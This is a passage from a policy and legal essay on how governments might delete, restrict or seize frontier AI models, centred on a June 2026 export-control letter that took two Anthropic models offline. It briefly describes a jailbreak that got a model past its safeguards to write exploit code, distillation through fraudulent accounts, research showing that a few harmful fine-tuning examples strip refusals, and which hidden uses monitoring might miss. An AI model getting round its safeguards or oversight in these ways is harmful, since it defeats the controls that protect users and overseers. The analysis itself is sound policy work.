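A court dealing with an American company needs less proof of deletion than a rival state would. It can take testimony under oath and jail people who lie, and employees who know about a hidden copy may report it. These methods work best against a company that wants to keep using the model, since several people would have to know about the copy, and less well against one engineer who has kept a copy on a drive. That risk is tolerable if the order is meant to protect users' privacy, but if the agency fears that the model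 will help someone make a pathogen, a single forgotten drive could defeat the order's purpose.

### What deletion leaves behind

Even if the agents seize every copy, the developer still has its code, its data and staff who know which experiments failed, so it could train the model again, probably at lower cost. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, matching the deleted model would take a third of the original computing power after one year and a ninth after two.

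An agency could also order deletion of the training data and code. The FTC made Everalbum delete photos as well as models, which makes sense because a company can't easily replace private photos. Deleting data would do less to a frontier developer, which trains largely on public text that it could collect again. Engineers would also keep what they know, so the government would need to restrain what they do next.

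Distilled models can also survive. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) describes Anthropic's February 2026 statement that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect its answers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. If each exchange averaged 8 kilobytes of text, the exchanges would total about 128 gigabytes, roughly a sixteenth of the size of the weights file in the worked case. They contain no weights, so an agent searching for copies of the model would have no reason to flag them.

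How much ability distillation transfers is uncertain. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure it and that it varies with the skill of the laboratory doing the distilling. But the article cites research suggesting that distilled models can have weaker limits on misuse than the originals. Deleting a dangerous model might therefore leave behind a somewhat less capable one that refuses fewer harmful requests. An American order could reach distilled models made by the developer, but not those made by a laboratory in China. Just Security proposes export restrictions and sanctions against such laboratories, which would make distillation more costly but wouldn't delete any models.

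### Keeping a way back

Deleted weights cannot be returned, unlike the steel mills, which the government gave back after 55 days. Wilf-Townsend calls model deletion an "irrevocable and potentially extreme loss" and wants judges to take that loss into account.

Agencies can also reverse their own orders. The FTC had banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering any service that could generate customer reviews. In December 2025 it set the order aside because it had decided that the settlement no longer served the public interest, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. Rytr was then free to offer the service again. If the order had required Rytr to delete its models, setting it aside would only have allowed the company to build new ones.

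A long deadline for deletion gives the courts time to rule before the developer's files are gone. Ninety days from the start of the steel seizure would have run to 7 July, five weeks after the Supreme Court ruled. But a government worried about hidden copies can't accept a long deadline. Keeping a sealed copy that neither side may use lets the developer delete its own files at once and still recover the model if it wins in court.

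The FTC's Everalbum order included a loosely similar arrangement. It let the company keep material it would otherwise have had to delete, if a court, a government agency or evidence-preservation rules required it to. The company had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after the obligation ended. However, Everalbum itself would have held the material, and a government that distrusts the developer would want someone else to hold the weights.

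A court is the obvious candidate to hold the sealed weights, since it is neutral and already stores sealed evidence, but clerks' offices aren't built to keep out foreign intelligence services. A commercial escrow firm might work, since such firms already hold source code in case a software supplier goes bankrupt, but it may be no harder to break into, and the government could pressure it. A national laboratory has guards and vaults, but it belongs to the executive branch, which the seal is also supposed to keep out.

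Encryption can reduce the need to trust the developer, the government or the court. Suppose an engineer encrypts the file and turns the key into a number. She draws a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each of the three a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two of them together can work out the key. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so nobody can work it out alone. (In practice, the arithmetic wraps around a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.) The court could then open the file together with whichever side won. The two sides could also open it without the court, but only if they agreed, and then they would hardly need the court.

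It would then matter much less who kept the encrypted file, and several places could hold copies in case one lost its own. Before sealing the file, both sides should check that it runs and that its answers match the public model's. Otherwise the developer could seal a useless file, or later claim that the government had. The machine that encrypts the file briefly holds the weights in readable form, so an inspector should wipe it afterward. She can check this machine because it is a single known device.

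A sealed copy suits a government that wants the model for itself or only wants the developer to stop using it for now. It is less suitable for an agency that wants the model gone, although a thief would need the encrypted file and two of the three points. A judge might allow the sealed copy until the last appeal is over and then order all three holders to destroy their points. But each point is a short number, and no holder could prove that they hadn't written it down.

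## Restraining the developer's own use

A government that can't be sure of destroying every copy of a model, or doesn't want to destroy them, can leave the files with the developer and limit how the developer uses them. Such an order is easy to reverse because the weights still exist. The United States tried one in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days.

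### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

That Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, the company needed a license to export or transfer either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and any company incorporated elsewhere.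 The letter therefore covered a bank in Frankfurt, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), had 90 minutes to comply. It switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running. "We believe this is a misunderstanding," the company told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

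### The disputed flaw

The trouble began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A technique that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

The administration treated this as an emergency. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the model or pull it. Emil Michael of the Pentagon later gave much the same account and said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

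That Friday, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

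Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The comparison is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence of what else the technique might have unlocked with more effort, which a cautious official would worry about. The government has not published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon, S&P Global (2026) reported.

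A ban on foreign users is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, which works just as well for Americans. Lutnick's stated reason fits the ban better. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

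### How access came back

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

On that date Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, letting the company provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who used it.

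Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, which then went to an older model. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved organizations.

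In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented a customer that sued over the controls, so it is not a neutral source, but its objection holds if its description of the letter is accurate.

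### What the order left alone

The order stopped public use within a few hours, and Anthropic's website soon showed Fable 5 as "currently unavailable," according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Its effect went much further than its wording, since millions of Americans lost a service that the letter did not forbid them to use. With the weights intact, Anthropic could restore the service within a day.

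Much less had to change inside the company. American employees could keep using both models, for instance to write code. The letter did not limit training, so Anthropic could fine-tune the model or start on a successor. It could also keep every stored copy, though it needed a license before sending one abroad.

Suppose the invented developer received the same letter. It would stop answering customers but keep its 24 stored files. That same evening, it could reassign the 500 servers that had been serving customers to its American researchers. If the government feared what the developer might build with the model, the letter would have freed up computing power for that work.

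### What an order could forbid, and who would notice a breach

Lutnick's letter was a fairly mild restraint. An order could go much further, up to a ban on any successor built from the model.

| Restraint | What it forbids | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No public release | Selling or offering the model to the public | Any customer |
| Approved users only | Serving anyone off a list, or of the wrong nationality | Auditors with account records, sometimes the developer's staff |
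| No transfer of weights | Sending the file to partners or abroad | Cloud providers with transfer records, the recipient's staff |
| No internal use | Running the model for the developer's own work | Staff, resident inspectors |
| No fine-tuning | Changing the model with further training | Staff, resident inspectors, testers with a reference copy |
| No successor | Training a new model from the weights, or from the model's answers | Cloud providers and power companies for large runs, staff and inspectors for small ones |

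Customers are best placed to notice when a developer violates a ban on release, but they are little help when the developer is allowed to serve some people and not others, because a forbidden user's account looks like any other. The developer may not know either, since a foreign user can borrow an American colleague's login.

A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer rents, how heavily it uses them and how much data moves between them. The provider could probably use this information to tell a large training run from a model serving customers, without reading any of the data. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data for weeks while little leaves the data center. A model serving customers receives a stream of short requests and sends back short answers. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries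 to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But reporting would be voluntary, and a developer that owns its data centers has no provider to report it.

Power use would also reveal a big training run. If a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, the 500 servers in the worked case draw

500 × 10 kilowatts = 5 megawatts.

A training run on 100,000 chips would take 12,500 eight-chip servers and 125 megawatts, which an electricity company could hardly miss. If the developer secretly kept five servers running for its own staff, they would draw 50 kilowatts, or 1 percent of the original 5-megawatt load. Fine-tuning on 50 servers would draw 500 kilowatts, or 10 percent, which ordinary changes in demand could hide.

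Current proposals for monitoring chips wouldn't reveal what a chip is doing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, in early December, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act and two related measures as part of the annual defense bill. Supporters want to be able to tell which country an exported chip has gone to. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has also said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Location checks would help against smuggling, but a chip in a known American data center could still be answering customers, training a forbidden successor, or both.

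The remaining option is to station inspectors inside the company. They could read the software logs that list each job on a cluster, who started it and how many chips it used, and could ask to see any job that looked wrong. The nearest thing so far is an outside auditor. On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord agreed to hire one by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor that a company hires under a voluntary accord might notice a breach of a ban but has no power to enforce the ban.

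Staff would know about most breaches before anyone else, though a team of five might keep a secret that a whole company couldn't.

If the government suspects that a developer has secretly fine-tuned the seized model, an inspector can compare the developer's file with the government's copy. The inspector has to get the developer's file first, and the comparison would not catch a new model trained from scratch on the seized model's answers.

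The order also has to define what counts as a successor. A model that starts from the old weights clearly counts, and so should a distilled one. But engineers could also train a new model from scratch using code the old model wrote. Comparing files would not reveal that connection, so the government would need to ban internal use of the old model as well. The revised FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

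### Is remote access an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that Kessler heads, administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes rules that apply to everyone. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used one to control access to an AI model.

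Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One of the regulations also lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, though this is a poor reason to bar a student from Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern.

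The harder legal question is whether a developer exports anything when it answers a customer's prompt. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 customer sends and receives text without seeing the weights or code.

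BIS's past statements favor the developer. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016, it added that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling an exchange with Fable 5 a release is "a considerable stretch."

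The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is useful but limited, because the exclusion concerns foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic itself has raised distillation by Chinese laboratories as a practical worry.

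Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might count as exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment for cyberattacks. If a model sends a foreign user working attack code, that code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with cover letters. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that.

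In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Critics of the June letter take this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. This is modest evidence, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and as of late November only the House had passed this one, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

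BIS can regulate remote use more neatly for chips, because the chips themselves cross a border. Under a rule that it released on 16 November, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million points of processing performance for one of the rule's controls, which is roughly 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips at 4,736 points each. Customers abroad can use a model that runs on servers in Virginia without any physical object crossing a border.

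Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself, and giving a foreign engineer access to the file is probably a release. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and has since rescinded it. Although controls on weights have the strongest legal basis, they would not have affected Fable 5's customers, because the file never leaves the developer's servers. They would stop the developer from moving the file to a foreign data center and would restrict its foreign staff.

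A developer could also escape export controls by publishing its weights, because the rules generally exempt widely available software. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that openly published models have so far avoided restrictions. Threatening controls to keep a model from China would backfire if it led the developer to publish the weights.

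No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

### Foreign staff and repairs

The June letter cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the two models just when the company had to repair one of them. To fix a safeguard, an engineer reproduces the bypass, looks at what the classifier missed, trains the classifier on similar examples and tries the attack again. A foreign engineer could not do any step that required Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned within days that such controls might keep out some of the researchers the company needed for the repairs, and would eventually make it hard for American laboratories to hire foreign talent.

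Officials had avoided this problem before. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the likely effect on American business.

Lutnick's second letter restored foreign employees' access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not to Fable 5. Read literally, the letter still barred foreign engineers from using the version whose safeguards needed fixing. Since both versions share an underlying model, these engineers could probably do much of the repair work using Mythos. Anthropic had the new classifier ready by 30 June, so the ban did not prevent the repair, though it may have delayed it.

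A better-drafted order would exempt repair staff from the start. If officials feared that a foreign employee might steal the weights, they could deny foreign employees access to the file but let them send logged requests to the model, so that engineers could still test each fix.

### Licensing by letter

The June executive order on voluntary reviews had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but companies now had a reason to volunteer. That month, at the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers. Asked in July what would happen if the next laboratory did not volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," S&P Global reported.

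The White House finalized its framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were mostly large, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it made public. A small developer could therefore break rules that its larger competitors had seen but it had not. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covered as an open question.

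Michael's later remarks strongly suggested that the government could still use the June method. On 19 October, according to Stan, he said when asked that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. He had recently become a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories.

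Critics object that this is a licensing system without a statute. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

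The main argument for the letter is speed. If a jailbreak really gave millions of people a cyber weapon, a public rulemaking would take far too long, and Commerce acted within hours. But Congress could keep that speed by letting officials suspend a model at once and requiring them to defend the decision before a judge within days. The critics' case is strongest on what happened after 12 June, when Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the restrictions without knowing what would be enough.

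The same letter might also work less well a second time. It took Fable 5 offline everywhere because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. If it can sort its customers by nationality when the next letter comes, it could bar only the foreign ones. The government would need a different law to switch the model off for Americans too, or to stop the company's own American staff from using it.

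## Whether the lab's staff must keep working

The June letter restricted what Anthropic could do with two of its models. A government that takes over a model may also need help from the developer's engineers, which an order about files can't guarantee.

### Running, repairing and replacing a model

An agency that only wants to run the model as it stands needs the fewest specialists. Its engineers have to keep the servers up, operate the inference software and notice when the answers go wrong. Suppose the agency in the worked case wants three people on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so the three posts take

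3 × 168 = 504 hours,

which is about 13 people at 40 hours each, or perhaps 15 once holidays and training count. Plenty of engineers outside the developer have run large models. They would still have to learn this developer's setup, and a few weeks of help from its own crew would save them a lot of guessing.

Repairing or retraining the model requires people who understand how the developer trained it. Some changes take little skill, though. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Making a model do something new reliably, without degrading what it already does well, takes much more skill.

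Building a successor model takes the most people and the rarest skills. Engineers have to choose the data and the design, keep a training run going on thousands of chips for weeks, and judge from early results whether to continue or start again. Their documents record these decisions but often don't explain how the engineers knew what to do.

### Allard's argument

John Allard, who blogs as jhallard, worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), he argues that a government can force its way into control of a leading lab but will find that the lab no longer leads. His argument has four premises:

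1. Much of the skill that keeps a lab at the frontier is tacit.
2. The people who have this skill can leave, or can stay and work less hard.
3. Coercion will make some of them do one or the other.
4. The frontier moves so fast that a lab which loses them soon falls behind.

He illustrates this with a hypothetical escalating conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government forces the company to fine-tune its model to remove refusals. The work takes twice as long because people stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their managers spend weeks reorganizing teams. Investors then worry that the government might take the company's secrets, so the company struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on computing. The government bails it out, takes board seats and ends up running a company that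 has fallen behind.

Allard calls this a thought experiment and says that he invented the specifics. The premises need evidence from elsewhere.

### How much of the skill is tacit

Allard writes that experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody inside the lab can explain, and that engineers may have to take apart a disappointing training run to learn what went wrong. He also points to Meta, which paid some researchers tens of millions of dollars to leave rival labs but still had not regained a place among the leaders when he wrote.

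Nuclear weapons offer a longer record. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers said that computer programs only approximated an explosion, so they used their judgment to decide how far a new design could safely depart from tested ones.

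MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how the bomb spread. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet they did not explode a copy until August 1949, four years after the first American test. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war, but did not test a bomb of its own until October 1952. Making the plutonium caused part of these delays, so design skill mattered less than the dates alone suggest. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the designers all retired without training anyone, a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

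A seized copy of the weights is more like a finished bomb than instructions for building one, because it works without its designers. Tacit knowledge therefore matters much less for running a seized model than for building its successor. Unlike a bomb's parts, the weights also don't corrode.

The Soviet and British programs eventually succeeded, which weakens the first premise a little. The need for tacit knowledge delayed them but did not make the Americans irreplaceable. AI labs may catch up faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. One of them, xAI, was less than three years old. It had hired experienced researchers from other labs, so its rise fits Allard's view that the skill travels with people. But its rise also means that a government that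 ruins one lab can still turn to another.

The United States kept its weapons designers for decades without forcing anyone to stay. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract from 1943 to 2006, so the designers there were university employees working for a government customer. A seized AI lab might keep more of its staff under a similar arrangement than under a federal manager.

### How fast a frozen copy falls behind

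A model that is no longer updated keeps its abilities but falls behind as its rivals improve. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that a leading model stays on top for a median of about seven weeks, and that the best openly published models trail the leading ones by about four months.

If the government took the best model in the world on the day of its release, that model would therefore probably be second best, or worse, within eight weeks. By the fourth or fifth month, anyone might be able to download one as good. Allard guessed that a model taken by the government would lose its lead within a quarter, and Epoch AI's figures suggest it would happen sooner.

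Losing the lead may not cost much, though. Arena, the leaderboard that Stanford HAI cites, gives each model a rating on the scale that chess players use, where a difference of *d* points means that the higher-rated side should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. With *d* = 22, voters should prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 percent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had 1,424 points, so voters should prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time. An office that uses the model to summarize reports would barely notice such gaps. But these votes mostly concern ordinary questions, and the gap could be much wider on difficult work such as finding flaws in software.

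Allard accepts that armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one, but he expects the lead to matter in contests such as cyberwarfare. The intelligence agency in the worked case would lose ground once the operators of foreign networks had a better model. An agency that uses the model to translate captured documents has no such opponent, so its copy could stay useful for years.

The agency could also copy each new model the developer finishes, but this works only while the developer's staff keep making them.

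### What the law can make people do

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and it binds the government as well as private employers. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect let prosecutors treat a worker as guilty of fraud for taking an advance on his wages and then quitting.

Courts also refuse to enforce employment contracts by ordering anyone to work. In the English case *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), a judge forbade the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing for a rival theater but said that he could not make her sing for the one she had signed with. American courts generally follow the same rule. In California, home to most of the leading labs, courts usually cannot even forbid someone to work for a rival, because state law voids most agreements not to compete. They can still forbid a departing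 engineer to use the company's trade secrets.

So the steel presidents who became Sawyer's managers in 1952 could have resigned. But the best precedent for what a government can do when a whole workforce stops work together is the coal seizure of 1946.

Truman took over the country's soft-coal mines that May during a strike, under a wartime law that let the government seize plants it needed. The companies' managers stayed on, as they later did in steel. Secretary of the Interior Julius Krug signed a contract with John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, and the miners went back to work. In November Lewis announced that the union was ending the contract. A federal judge ordered him to withdraw the announcement while the court considered whether the union could end it, but about 400,000 miners struck against the government anyway.

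The judge held Lewis and the union in contempt of court and fined him $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. Lewis sent the miners back on 7 December. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt findings and cut the union's fine to $700,000, with another $2.8 million to pay if it didn't comply. The Court held that laws that normally stopped federal judges from banning strikes did not protect the union, because the government was the employer.

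The fines brought the miners back within days. But the court punished the union that called the strike and the union's leader, not individual miners. An individual did not violate the wartime law merely by stopping work. If a dozen AI researchers each resigned for their own reasons, a judge would have no union to fine and no strike to forbid. Miners also had few better places to go, whereas a leading researcher can find a new job within a week.

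Congress could go further and draft the lab's staff. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that military conscription is not involuntary servitude, and in 1950 Congress passed a draft aimed at doctors. Four days after the coal seizure, Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the army. The House agreed almost at once, but the Senate refused.

Even a draft would secure only the staff's attendance. Krug would have noticed a slowdown at a coal mine within a week because he could count the tons it produced, but nobody can count the good ideas a researcher keeps to herself. Allard expects officials to measure what they can, such as benchmark scores and compliance paperwork, and to miss the lab's loss of speed until rivals have overtaken it. For earlier warning, officials could track how many senior people have left and whether experiments and fine-tunes take longer than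 they did in the months before the takeover.

### The order to retrain Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 came close to testing this. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth had directed that every Defense Department AI contract allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. This conflicted with limits in Anthropic's contract that the Pentagon had accepted.

When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, it was unclear whether he wanted only those limits dropped or also wanted Claude retrained. Dropping the limits would have taken new paperwork, and the company's engineers could have carried on as before. Retraining would have required its researchers to undo their own work.

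Rozenshtein thought the law somewhat favored the government on the contract terms. An order to retrain would have been harder to defend, because a retrained Claude looks like a new product, and it is doubtful whether the Act lets the president order a company to make something it doesn't sell. He compared it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would have had a better case. A court would also have had to decide the unsettled question of whether forcing a company to change its model's values violates the company's freedom of speech.

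Even if the government had won on every point, the order would have bound Anthropic, which could have faced criminal penalties for refusing, but not the particular people who knew how to do the retraining. If the company had assigned them to the job, they could have quit.

With a copy of the weights, the Pentagon would have needed the lab's staff less. The experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that the Pentagon's own engineers could have removed most of the refusals themselves. But they would then have had to test whether the altered model picked targets well, which would have been harder without the people who built it.

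After the government dropped Anthropic, the White House set a new policy in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It requires the security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. They must also bring in models from several suppliers, which gives them less reason to fight over any one company's staff.

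Events after February also cast doubt on Allard's view that the mere threat of a takeover would cause a lab to start losing money and talent. By November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the research nonprofit METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. But Anthropic had successfully defied the threat, which may have pleased the employees Allard expected to leave, and a lab that gave in could have fared worse.

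Researchers who left the lab would not necessarily move frontier AI development abroad, either. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could easily stop a company from moving its chips, money and weights overseas. Individual researchers could probably leave, but their knowledge alone would probably not be enough to compete with American companies. If so, most would do better to join an American rival, and the country would lose less than the seized lab did.

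The government might also drive out people who wanted to stay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that work on an AI crisis will often require security clearances that only U.S. citizens can get, and that a significant share of AI experts in the United States are not citizens. The June letter had already shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of two models without requiring clearances.

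### What automation changes

Allard raises the best objection to his own argument. Labs are trying to automate their research, and the fewer people a lab needs, the less power its staff have to resist. He contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. Governments know how to replace executives, regulate them or hold them personally liable. A patient government might simply wait until the researchers mattered less.

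Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact number is somewhat suspect, though the ratings would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole increase. The company rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work*, 2026).

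METR's study is more independent. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that they put the speed-up at 1.9 times on the company's own index, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI use. They also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarized their view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

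People also remain the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of Claude's code as the new bottleneck. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you don't speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. If Claude did 26 percent of the work in no time at all, and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go

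1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. With 90 percent automated it would go ten times as fast, and the people doing the last tenth would hold up everything if they left. Automation could therefore leave a lab with fewer people who matter, each of whom matters more. A government might find it easier to keep ten people happy than 200, but losing two of the ten would hurt far more.

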